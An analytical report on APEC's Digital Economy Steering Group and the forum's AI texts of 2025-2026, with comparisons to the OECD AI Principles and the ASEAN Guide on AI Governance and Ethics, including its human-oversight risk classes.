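# The APEC Digital Economy Steering Group and AI governance in the Asia-Pacific

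## What APEC and its Digital Economy Steering Group are and how they work

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum in which 21 economies around the Pacific discuss trade, investment and the policies that affect them. Ministers from 12 countries founded it in Canberra in November 1989. Its Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG) is the committee of officials that handles digital trade, data and related policy, and it now regularly discusses artificial intelligence. The group also helps follow up on the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026-2030), the forum's first AI programme, which leaders adopted in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025.

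AI governance means the laws, standards and agreements with which governments try to steer how companies build and use AI. APEC matters to AI governance mainly because of its membership. Its 21 members account for 61% of world GDP, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Apec official says member countries working hard for consensus on trade* (2025). Five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Peru and Chile), five in East Asia (China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong) and seven in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines and Brunei). The other four are Russia, Australia, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea. India has asked to join but is not a member.

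APEC calls its members "economies" because a member must be a separate economy but need not be a sovereign state. This allows Hong Kong and Taiwan to be members alongside China. All three joined in 1991, and Taiwan participates as "Chinese Taipei".

APEC is a small organisation. Its members contribute a total of 5 million US dollars a year, according to APEC's *How we work*. This money pays for a secretariat in Singapore and some of the projects. Members finance other projects themselves, and APEC calls these "self-funded".

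### How a text rises, and what can stop it

Most APEC business starts in working groups and expert groups of officials, where a member proposes something such as a workshop, a study or a set of principles. Four committees coordinate these groups. Above the committees are the senior officials, one delegation per member, who meet several times a year under that year's host economy (South Korea in 2025, China in 2026). According to APEC, working groups make recommendations to senior officials, senior officials report to ministers, and ministers prepare recommendations for the leaders' meeting near the end of the year. The leaders' declaration also sets priorities for the groups.

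APEC works by consensus at every level, so members adopt a text only if none of them objects. This applies even to small administrative matters. In February 2025, the chair of the DESG's privacy subgroup suggested dropping one of its reports to the parent group to reduce the Secretariat's work. According to Taiwan's National Development Council, the chair shelved the idea because the United States wanted to consult at home first.

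The Committee on Trade and Investment, one level up, met in Guangzhou in February 2026 to consider ten proposals for endorsement. Three concerned AI. The United States proposed policy dialogues on digital trade and AI innovation, China a project on how digital trade rules are changing with AI, and Indonesia an exchange of good practice on AI in trade procedures. At least one economy had comments on each of the ten, so the committee endorsed none of them at the meeting and gave members until 25 February to respond. A comment does not veto a proposal and may only request a change of wording. Under the procedure in APEC's *Committee on Trade and Investment (CTI) Chair's Report* (2026), members who do not reply by the deadline are counted as agreeing. Proposers therefore don't need explicit approval from all 21 members, but a single reply can delay even a proposal for a workshop.

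The effect of an endorsement depends on who gives it. When a working group endorses a project, the proposer can go ahead with it. When senior officials endorse a report or work programme, they direct APEC's own groups. They can also create a group or let one lapse, but they cannot instruct a government. A ministers' statement or leaders' declaration carries more political weight because of who issues it, but it is also non-binding, so a member that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty. APEC describes its process as having "no binding commitments or treaty obligations".

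Texts without legal force are still not easy to agree on, because members care about what they appear to have accepted. In May 2022, a meeting of APEC trade officials ended without a joint statement. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported the Chinese foreign ministry's explanation that certain members had raised politically sensitive issues, and a Japanese minister's account of big differences over the wording on Russia. That November, the leaders worked around the same disagreement by writing that "most" members condemned the war in Ukraine, as PBS's *Asia-Pacific leaders condemn war, renew calls for open trade* (2022) describes.

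When members cannot agree on a text, the chair can also issue one in its own name. APEC's *Cooperation in Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Chinese planning paper from May, listed an "Initiative on Data for Growth" as the expected result of a roundtable in July. APEC instead published a chair's statement afterwards, with a footnote recording that "varying views" had come up.

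Because APEC works by consensus, one economy's objection can also threaten a group's existence. The mandate of the Chemical Dialogue, another body under the trade committee, was due to expire at the end of 2025, and one economy opposed an extension, arguing that other organisations already covered the work. APEC's *Sub-Fora Convenors' Reports* (2025) records the disagreement as unresolved in March of that year. The committee's February 2026 list of its subordinate groups no longer included the Chemical Dialogue.

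### The Digital Economy Steering Group

The DESG succeeded the Electronic Commerce Steering Group, which APEC set up in 1999 and moved under the Committee on Trade and Investment in 2007. In Port Moresby in November 2018, senior officials agreed to create the DESG by merging the e-commerce group's work with that of a temporary body on the internet economy. Because of this merger, the DESG reports to the trade committee on e-commerce and digital trade, and directly to senior officials on the wider digital agenda.

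The DESG's terms of reference, which APEC (2022) circulated to the trade committee, mostly cover procedure. Members choose a chair and two vice-chairs by consensus for two years, each from a different economy. The group meets twice a year, alongside the senior officials' meetings. A quorum is 14 economies, and if the group falls short twice in a row, senior officials must decide whether it should continue. Companies, civil society and academics may attend by invitation. At the first meeting of 2025, 17 economies took part and Google attended.

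Under the same document, the DESG would expire on 31 December 2025 unless senior officials explicitly renewed it. Ten members, including the United States and China, spent part of 2025 redrafting its terms. The group met in Guangzhou five weeks after the expiry date, so senior officials evidently renewed it. Ichwan Makmur Nasution, an official in Indonesia's communications ministry, chairs the group.

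The DESG's main standing task is to oversee the APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap (AIDER), a work programme that leaders welcomed in 2017. APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* lists the Roadmap's eleven focus areas, including broadband, interoperability (getting different systems to work together), trust and security, the free flow of data, and e-commerce. None of them mentions AI, although APEC (2025) links the AI Initiative's objectives to the Roadmap.

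The DESG oversees the Roadmap largely by collecting information. Each year it asks the other APEC groups what they have done and sorts the answers under the eleven headings. APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group 2024 Report* (2024) lists 115 initiatives across 23 groups for 2024. Twenty-seven dealt with inclusiveness and one with measuring the digital economy. A workshop on public-private partnerships in AI was placed under interoperability. Most of the entries are workshops, with some studies and toolkits, and the annex treats completing the listed projects as attaining the focus area. The report therefore shows how active APEC has been, but not whether any member changed a law or a practice as a result.

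The Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG) is easily confused with the DESG because the two share the follow-up of the AI Initiative and have the same programme director at the Secretariat. The TELWG is older, dating from 1990, and its work is closer to engineering. APEC's *Telecommunications and Information Working Group* describes work on networks, cybersecurity and equipment testing, including an arrangement under which participating economies accept each other's test results for telecommunications products. The group also prepares meetings of telecommunications ministers, who met in Chengdu in 2026 under the title "APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting". Its papers, such as APEC's *Telecommunications and Information Working Group 2021-2025 Strategic Plan* (2021), go to the committee on economic and technical cooperation, not the trade committee. Broadly, the TELWG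 deals with telecommunications infrastructure, and the DESG with the trade and data that pass through it. The DESG's terms of reference call for the two groups to hold a joint meeting every year.

### What the group does about AI

One of the four policy dialogues at the DESG's first meeting of 2025 was on "responsible AI". Delegates described how their governments regulate AI risks, and some raised cultural bias in large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the need for ways to test for it. Of the nine workshops and studies the group had planned for the year, four were about AI. Two of these were from Peru, one was from South Korea and one was from China. One of the Peruvian projects looked at whether AI could improve product recalls.

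The second meeting of that year took place in Incheon, South Korea, in July. Delegates discussed AI governance, privacy, cybersecurity, and how to align digital regulations more closely across quite different legal systems. They also discussed AI's energy use and electronic waste. Nasution described the aim as "building alignment where possible and respecting diversity where needed". APEC (2025) reported dialogues and current and proposed projects from the two-day meeting, but no rule, standard or joint position on AI.

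The February 2026 meeting in Guangzhou followed the same pattern. Its dialogue on AI skills covered how members teach people to use AI and how they prepare workers and institutions for its effects. Other sessions covered live-stream shopping, children's safety online and the measurement of digital trade. APEC's *Digital Trade, AI and Online Safety in Focus at Asia-Pacific Policy Discussion* (2026) calls such policy dialogues the backbone of the meeting, which seems true of the group's work in general. In July 2026, members used APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) to give the DESG a more explicit role on AI, which was to host more policy dialogues.

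Between meetings, the group's work consists of projects. A typical one, from Chinese Taipei, was a one-day workshop in September 2025 on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts learn from data without exposing the people in it. APEC published the 33-page proceedings five months later as *Workshop on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026). A 2026 project in APEC's database (2026) is a dialogue on the cross-border data flows that AI development needs. China proposed and is funding it, and the co-sponsors include Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia.

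Officials who write AI policy at home may find this work useful, particularly in governments with few specialists. It is hard to establish whether they do, because the group reports on the events it held but not on what participants did afterwards.

### The Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The DESG and its predecessor have produced one scheme that requires much more of its participants, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR). A company that moves customers' data from, say, Japan to Mexico falls under two privacy laws, and neither regulator can easily see what happens in the other country. The CBPR address this long-standing problem with a common set of rules that a company can adopt on top of domestic law, and a certificate showing that it has done so.

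APEC took several years to build the system. Ministers endorsed a set of privacy principles, the APEC Privacy Framework, in 2004. In 2007 they launched a "pathfinder", APEC's term for an initiative that some members start without waiting for the rest. Leaders committed to the finished system in Honolulu in November 2011.

A company can apply for certification only after its government has opted in. An outside assessor, which APEC calls an "accountability agent", compares the company's privacy policies and practices with the common rules and certifies the company if they match. Assessors also need recognition from APEC and have to renew it. IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, and the audit firm Schellman both renewed theirs between August 2024 and March 2025. A related scheme covers firms that only process data on behalf of others.

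APEC has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, so national authorities have to enforce the scheme's rules. A certified company has publicly promised to follow them, and a privacy or consumer regulator with suitable powers can hold it to that promise under domestic law. Under the Cross-border Privacy Enforcement Arrangement of July 2010, privacy authorities share information and help each other with cases that cross a border. In an economy that has not joined the scheme, the certificate gives a regulator nothing to enforce. None of the DESG's AI projects described above has an assessor, a certificate or a regulator.

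Take-up has been modest. In January 2020 eight economies took part, according to APEC's *Digital Economy Steering Group* (2020): Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The Philippines has since joined, bringing the total to nine of APEC's 21 members. China and Russia do not take part. At the privacy subgroup's meeting in February 2025, no other member expressed a wish to join.

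APEC's page on the scheme does not give the total number of certified companies. Taiwan had only one after at least five years in the system, though the National Development Council noted that several others, in finance, health and online shopping, were considering certification. Taiwan is only one of nine participating economies, but its figure suggests that opening a voluntary scheme does not ensure that companies will use it.

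On 21 April 2022 seven of the nine participants, all but Australia and Mexico, announced a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum. Japan's trade ministry (METI) published the founding text, the *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration* (2022). It gives commercial and technical reasons for the Forum: data flows keep growing, regulatory barriers threaten to hold back the digital economy, and an international certification system built on the APEC one would help to bridge different privacy laws. Membership is open "in principle" to any jurisdiction that accepts the Forum's aims. Governments outside APEC could not join the original scheme, so letting them in was a substantial and probably sufficient reason to create a separate body. The demand also seems to have been real, since *From APEC to Global*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, puts the number of interested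 countries at over a dozen.

The founders may also have had a political motive, which was to develop the rules without members such as China. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Declaration* does not mention China, and nothing in it proves this motive, but the decision rules lend the idea some support. Inside APEC, decisions in the DESG and its privacy subgroup need the consent of members that never joined the scheme. In the Forum, only participants have a say, and a newcomer needs the agreement of all of them, so any founder can keep China out. The timing also fits, though it is weak evidence on its own. The declaration came two months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a month before the trade officials failed to agree on a statement. The two motives are compatible, since leaving APEC both opened the scheme to the rest of the world and removed the non-participants'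 veto.

The founders of the new system planned to move all of APEC's certification operation into it. According to the questions and answers attached to the Philippine National Privacy Commission's copy of the *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration*, the new system is independent of APEC's, and certified companies will be recognized in it automatically. APEC's system did not close immediately. APEC's privacy subgroup was still hearing reports on it in 2025, and in October 2026 the DESG's page still described it as operating, with nine participating economies.

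## What the United States and China agreed on AI in APEC, 2025-2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, APEC issued at least five texts on AI or digital technology in the name of all its members, including the United States and China. None is binding, but either government could have refused wording it disliked, so the texts are a fair guide to what both could accept.

### Gyeongju, November 2025

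South Korea, the host that year, proposed the AI Initiative (MLex, *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative*, 2025). Leaders set three goals in it (APEC, 2025). The first is "successful AI transformation", which means that members assess their readiness for AI and share policies that have worked. The second is to build skills among officials, companies, workers and the general public. The third is to attract investment in data centres, networks and the power supply they need.

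The Initiative's wording is soft throughout, and a government could act consistently with it without changing anything at home. Nine of the sentences and clauses open with "encourage". The reviews of AI readiness, the exchange of policies and the companies' efforts to promote investment are all voluntary. Leaders directly tell member economies that they "should" do something only once, when they call for making it easier to invest in AI infrastructure. They also acknowledge members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies".

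The Initiative contains nothing on testing models before release or reporting incidents, and it places no duty on developers. It does not use the words "risk" or "safety". Leaders want AI to be secure, reliable and trustworthy, but they do not define these terms. This is not very surprising for a trade forum, since most APEC members have no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) and have more pressing problems with skills and electricity. The United States and China do have frontier developers, and the Initiative leaves those companies free to decide whether to test their models.

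Leaders assigned the follow-up to the DESG and the TELWG, and encouraged other APEC groups to build the Initiative into their own plans "where appropriate" and share information about their work on it with the two groups. The DESG and the TELWG review progress at their joint meeting each year, with a final review in 2030. The DESG also covers the Initiative in its annual Roadmap report to senior officials. The Initiative sets no indicators, and a member with nothing to report faces no consequence, so the reviews will probably resemble the lists of activities that the DESG already produces.

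The Initiative also mentions a new Asia-Pacific AI Center, which is to train people, promote innovation and help governments in the region share information. South Korea decided to create the Center and is to fund and run it; the other leaders only "acknowledge" that decision.

In his closing remarks in Gyeongju, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to GDN Online, a Bahraini news site. The proposal does not appear in the Initiative, the two statements from Chengdu or the technology statement that leaders endorsed in Shenzhen a year later, so the United States has not endorsed it through any of these texts. Its absence is weak evidence about the organization's prospects, because China can found it with whichever governments want to join and does not need the consent of all 21 APEC members.

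### Chengdu, July 2026

China took over as host in 2026 and held two meetings on AI in Chengdu. On 23 July, ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy adopted APEC's *Chengdu Statement* (2026). On 24 July, a High-Level Forum on AI issued a separate statement.

The ministers' text has higher standing than the forum's. APEC's *Digital and AI Ministers Issue Joint Statement* (2026) describes the ministers' text as reflecting their "consensus outcomes". According to APEC's *High-Level Forum Issued Statement on AI Development in the Asia-Pacific* (2026), business leaders, researchers and international organisations attended the forum alongside ministers and senior officials. The forum's statement is still written in the name of "APEC member economies".

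The ministers and the forum use the same words to encourage members to back open-source AI models and projects, provided that these have "strong security assurance" during development and use. Open-source developers publish their models so that others can run and adapt them, which spreads access but makes a model hard to withdraw if it turns out to be dangerous. Neither text defines strong security assurance or names anyone to judge it. Governments that want open models to spread can cite this wording, but governments that distrust another country's open models can also cite its security condition.

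The ministers went further on risk than the leaders had in Gyeongju. They acknowledged data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of AI, expressed "deep concern" about the scams, and encouraged industry to become more accountable. These risks mostly involve criminals, and the ministers did not discuss models that act against their developers' intentions.

The forum's promise to "work to facilitate cross-border data flows", which APEC calls critical to AI development, is probably the firmest statement on AI in either text. Accepting it was not trivial for China, because Chinese law requires a security review before companies send some kinds of data abroad. The forum also commended "market-oriented and innovation-driven" AI policies.

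In the Chengdu Statement, the ministers used the word "encourage" 18 times in 18 paragraphs and set no deadline, budget or measure of progress. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) is therefore generous in calling it an "action framework" for the coming years. The headline of APEC's own report on the forum, *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), is more accurate, because most of the material on AI in the two texts is about getting people and companies to use it.

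### Shenzhen, November 2026

China hoped for more from the leaders' meeting. In May it was already planning a "Shenzhen Declaration", according to Xinhua's *Second Senior Officials' Meeting of APEC China 2026 held in Shanghai* (2026). APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026) reports that by late August China had proposed a set of outcomes, including one on AI. On 13 November, five days before the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry still expected a declaration and practical results on AI, according to CRI's *China erwartet Verabschiedung von Shenzhen-Erklärung von APEC-Staats- und -Regierungschefs* (2026).

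On 16 November, APEC described a draft statement on AI that China was proposing, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The statement would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, call for safe and trusted development, and urge action on digital divides. The next day Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI. He mentioned discussions of safe deployment and responsible use, but the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) does not specify what members had agreed.

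On 19 November the leaders endorsed APEC's *Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is mainly about employment. The statement mentions AI only in the name of the AI Initiative, and otherwise refers to "digital and emerging technologies". No public record establishes whether it is a rewritten version of China's draft or a separate text, but it is the innovation paper among the three documents that accompanied the leaders' main text. It addresses many of the same topics as the draft, including health care, education, energy and wider digital access. It omits the call for safe and trusted development, and mentions safety only in the context of occupational safety. Its passages on jobs include an unqualified promise to protect workers' rights.

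The leaders' main text, APEC's *Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), has a little more on safety. Leaders support "responsible approaches" to technology and encourage members to address misuse. But the Outlook's innovation section also mentions AI only in the Initiative's name.

Several phrases in the two Shenzhen texts closely match earlier APEC wording, with the broader term in place of "AI":

| Earlier text | Earlier wording | Shenzhen wording |
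|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative, 2025 | "Building AI Capacities at All Levels" | "building digital and emerging technologies capabilities at all levels" |
| AI Initiative, 2025 | "navigate the AI transition" | "navigating the digital and emerging technologies transition" |
| AI Initiative, 2025 | "digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge" | "digital and emerging technologies literacy and foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" |
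| Chengdu Statement, 2026 | "deliberate misuse of AI and other emerging technologies" | "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies" |

The drafters seem to have taken existing sentences about AI and replaced the term, which would explain the awkward phrase "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". The texts give no reason for the change, and there is no public account of who asked for it.

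Leaders also changed the follow-up, making the Human Resource Development Working Group, which deals with jobs and training, responsible for the new statement. This makes sense for a text about employment. Progress will appear in the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation. "Other relevant APEC fora" are to help. These could include the DESG, which still has the AI Initiative to follow up, but leaders did not name it, so it has no assigned part in their newest technology statement.

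The leaders' main text also lost its usual title, "Declaration", and was called an "Outlook" instead, which makes no legal difference. Officials did not explain the change, according to *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Xinhua had first reported that the leaders adopted a declaration. Lianhe Zaobao also cites Nikkei's observation that APEC's website briefly listed the Outlook among past leaders' declarations and then removed it.

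### The same week, outside the forum

While officials were finishing these texts, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips by renting computing power in data centres abroad, and AsiaOne reported that Washington moved to stop this on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders endorsed the statement. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

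On the same day, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. That week, Chen said publicly that AI should benefit all of humanity and should not belong exclusively to particular countries or groups, according to Sing Tao Daily's *APEC深圳峰會成果文件磋商啟動 中方強調AI應普惠全人類* (2026).

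Both positions are compatible with everything the two governments accepted in APEC. The texts do not require regulation, so Trump could reject it without contradicting them. Leaders support wider access to digital tools, but the ministers in Chengdu had limited the sharing of AI knowledge and technology to voluntary sharing "on mutually acceptable terms". An American official could cite that wording to defend the chip rule.

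Trump and Xi also met during the summit, and they held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. *Shenzhen APEC* (Singh, 2026) lists the four points of the three-way declaration as reform of the United Nations, stable petroleum supplies, immunities for officials, and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought. None of the points concerns AI, and the Shenzhen employment statement does not mention any bilateral agreement on AI.

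### What consensus is worth

A record like this is commonly read either as evidence that consensus is useful, because it keeps rivals talking and lets ideas spread without anyone having to concede anything, or as evidence that consensus limits a text to what nobody objects to.

*APEC不签条约* ("APEC signs no treaties"), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, defends the first reading (听风译码, 2026). It argues that APEC has lasted 37 years because its decisions are not binding. It compares the forum to a group chat for flat owners in one building, where nobody can issue a fine, but everyone knows by the next day if an owner blocks the shared corridor. It also acknowledges the drawback that any member can slow the rest down and nobody can force a member to deliver.

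The texts partly support this. American and Chinese officials worked on the same documents during a year when their governments were fighting over chips, and Singh thinks it commendable that all 21 members took part in Shenzhen and adopted a text at all. Officials do reuse wording across APEC meetings, as the open-source sentence and the table above show, and one of the two powers might have been expected to resist some of it. For example, in Shenzhen the leaders repeated the promise to cooperate on cross-border data flows, although they paired it with data protection and privacy.

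The group chat comparison works less well for AI. Neighbours can shame an owner who blocks the corridor because everyone can tell when it is blocked. APEC's AI texts are too loose for this. If a member has only agreed to encourage something where appropriate, the others cannot show that it broke its word. It is also hard to show that ideas are spreading, since the only evidence so far is that phrases have moved from one APEC document to another. Better evidence would be a government changing a policy, or carrying out a voluntary readiness review, because of the Initiative. Such cases may still appear, as the Initiative is only in its first year.

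The second reading explains more of the omissions. The AI Initiative, the two Chengdu statements and the Shenzhen employment statement do not mention chips or export controls, the two powers' main dispute over AI. The Gyeongju declaration also left out the World Trade Organization, which analysts quoted by GDN Online saw as reflecting Washington's views. Leaders left it out again in Shenzhen, according to Nippon.com's *(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao adds that the Outlook does not mention rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the meeting as a whole.

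Agreement on a term at one APEC meeting does not guarantee its use at the next, and leaders can drop a term that ministers have already settled. All 21 members accepted the term "AI" in the leaders' Initiative of 2025, and their ministers used it freely in July 2026. Four months later, the leaders' statement on technology hardly used it.

The second reading fits the AI texts better, though the first is partly true. The meetings gave American and Chinese officials regular occasions to discuss AI, which could matter if their governments ever want a more demanding agreement. So far the two countries have used them to agree on skills, investment and the wider use of AI, and have dealt with their disputes over chips elsewhere.

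## The OECD AI Principles and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

In APEC, governments agreed to promote AI skills and investment but wrote very little about how companies should build or use AI. Many of the same governments had already addressed this in the OECD AI Principles of 2019 and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of 2024. Both documents are voluntary, like APEC's commitments, and describe what a company with an AI system should do.

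### The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares the policies of its 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, and writes common standards. On 22 May 2019, its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and universities had done the preparatory work in four meetings.

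The first half of the text contains five principles. They are for "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in an AI system, including companies that only operate one. In their current form they are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should build in safeguards such as human oversight.
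- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
- Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that misbehaves.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for their systems, keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks throughout a system's life.

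The second half of the OECD AI Principles recommends that governments invest in AI research, widen access to data and computing power, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably spread more widely than any of the principles. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce content, predictions, decisions or other results that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This includes both a chatbot and a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay. The OECD added "content" in November 2023 to make clear that the definition includes generative AI.

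A larger revision followed on 3 May 2024. Adherents, the governments that have formally signed up to the Recommendation, added passages on disinformation, misuse, and overriding or shutting down harmful systems. They also expanded the text on risk management and moved it under accountability. They replaced the second principle's 2019 title, "Human-centred values and fairness", with its present, more political one.

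Governments outside the OECD can also adhere to its AI Principles. In its report to the OECD Council, the OECD (2024) listed 46 adherents as of December 2023: all 38 members and eight others. Ten of the 46 are in APEC, comprising eight OECD members (Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States) plus Peru and Singapore. The European Union had brought the total to 47 by May 2024 (OECD, 2024), and Saudi Arabia has joined since. Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* counts ten adherents from outside the OECD, which matches the original eight plus the EU and Saudi Arabia. The number of APEC adherents had therefore probably stayed at ten of its 21 members.

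China, Russia and Indonesia have not adhered to the OECD principles, but they accepted much the same principles through the G20, to which all three belong. In Osaka in June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, G20 leaders welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. Including these three, 13 APEC members have accepted some version of the principles. The other eight are Brunei, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea, the Philippines, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam.

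Welcoming the G20 version did not make the three countries adherents to the OECD Principles, and because the G20 text dates from 2019, they have not accepted the later changes either. Still, six years before Gyeongju, both Washington and Beijing had accepted principles drawn from a text on safety, transparency and accountability. The AI Initiative, which does not mention safety, is weaker than what the two governments could agree on in 2019. The need for consensus between rivals therefore can't fully explain why the Initiative omits safety. APEC's focus on trade and the worse relations between the two governments in 2025 may both have contributed.

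The OECD follows up on its AI Principles mainly by inviting national contact points, twice a year, to report their governments' AI policies, including budgets and target groups. It publishes the answers in an online database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 from adherents and the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017.

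The OECD concluded from this that adherents are implementing the Recommendation, but the figures are weaker evidence than that suggests, because governments report on themselves and many would have written an AI strategy anyway. The OECD also found that the strategies overlapped considerably with its principles, but principles this broad would match almost any strategy. It acknowledged that few adherents have a system for evaluating their strategies' effectiveness. The database is still a more direct record of government policy than the DESG's annual list of workshops.

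Better evidence of the OECD principles' influence is that lawmakers and officials have borrowed from them. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use the updated definition of an AI system, so wording from a voluntary text now helps determine whom binding rules cover. South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye built their national strategies or governance frameworks on the principles. Within APEC, Japan referred to them when setting up discussions at its AI Strategy Council. These cases show that the principles have influenced officials, but they do not show that any company changed a product because of them.

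Any government may adhere to the OECD scheme. The principles are addressed to everyone who builds or runs AI, and the recommendations to governments. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee checks progress and must report to the Council again by May 2029, but nobody checks companies. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding and only creates an "expectation that Adherents will do their best". A government that ignores it faces no penalty and risks little more than having a short entry in a public database.

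### The ASEAN Guide

All seven of APEC's Southeast Asian members also belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste belong to ASEAN but not APEC; Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. That may change, because all current OECD members adhere to them, and Indonesia and Thailand became the first ASEAN candidates for OECD membership in 2024, according to RSIS's *Signalling Policy Credibility* (2025).

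ASEAN's then ten member governments endorsed the Guide in February 2024. The Guide is mainly for companies and other organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, which predicts, classifies or recommends, in commercial and non-military settings (ASEAN, 2024). Most of the advice is for deployers, which put AI systems to use, rather than developers, which build them. Shorter chapters contain advice for governments on matters such as training, research funding and public awareness.

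The Guide has seven principles:

1. Transparency and explainability: companies should disclose when they use AI and be able to explain its decisions.
2. Fairness and equity: they should test systems regularly for bias and correct what they find.
3. Security and safety: they should assess risks before launch and protect systems against attack.
4. Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and not trick them into bad decisions.
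5. Privacy and data governance: companies should control who can see personal data and collect no more than they need.
6. Accountability and integrity: people should answer for what a system decides, and record and correct its errors.
7. Robustness and reliability: a system should give consistent results and cope with unexpected input.

The principles in the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics overlap heavily with the OECD's, which the Guide cites as an example of earlier work. The clearest difference is that none of ASEAN's headings mentions human rights, the rule of law or democracy. ASEAN's governments include one-party states and, in Myanmar, a military regime, so they would have found it hard to agree on such a heading.

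The Guide is much more practical than the OECD text. It turns the principles into four components of a company's AI governance. The first is internal structures, such as an ethics board and clear responsibilities, with an allowance for small companies that cannot staff a board. The second is deciding how much human involvement a system needs. The third is operations management, from data collection through testing to monitoring after launch. The fourth is communication with the people affected. An annex covers these components in 39 questions, which ASEAN adapted from a questionnaire by Singapore's data protection regulator.

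### Choosing the level of human involvement

For the second component, a company first estimates how likely a system is to harm people and how severe that harm would be. It also considers how many people the system could affect, whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is practical. A person cannot approve each order in high-speed financial trading, for example.

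The result puts the system into one of three risk classes. If severity and probability are both low, the risk is minimal and the system may work with little human intervention. Medium-risk systems need full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. If either severity or probability is high, the company should treat the system as high-risk and keep it under close human control.

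The Guide offers three forms of human involvement:

| Form | Who decides | ASEAN's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person decides, and the system only gives recommendations | A doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of AI |
| Human-over-the-loop | The system acts, and a person supervises and can step in | A driver who watches over a self-driving car |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts alone, with no option to override it | Product recommendations in an online shop |

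ASEAN warns that human review is not always an effective safeguard. If a system is usually right, its reviewer may get used to clicking "approve" and miss the occasional error, which the Guide calls the "rubber stamping risk".

The method is sensible, but it has no numerical scale and no fixed list of high-risk uses. Each company defines "harm" for its own sector and rates its own system. Two companies could in good faith assign the same model to different risk classes, and a company that wants to save on staff has a reason to choose the lower one.

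### Generative AI and later steps

The 2024 Guide covered generative AI only briefly, listing six risks that a later text should address. ASEAN's digital ministers launched that text at their meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025. PDPC's *Three Guides Unveiled at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) 2025* (2025), a notice from Singapore's data protection regulator, presents it alongside two guides on personal data.

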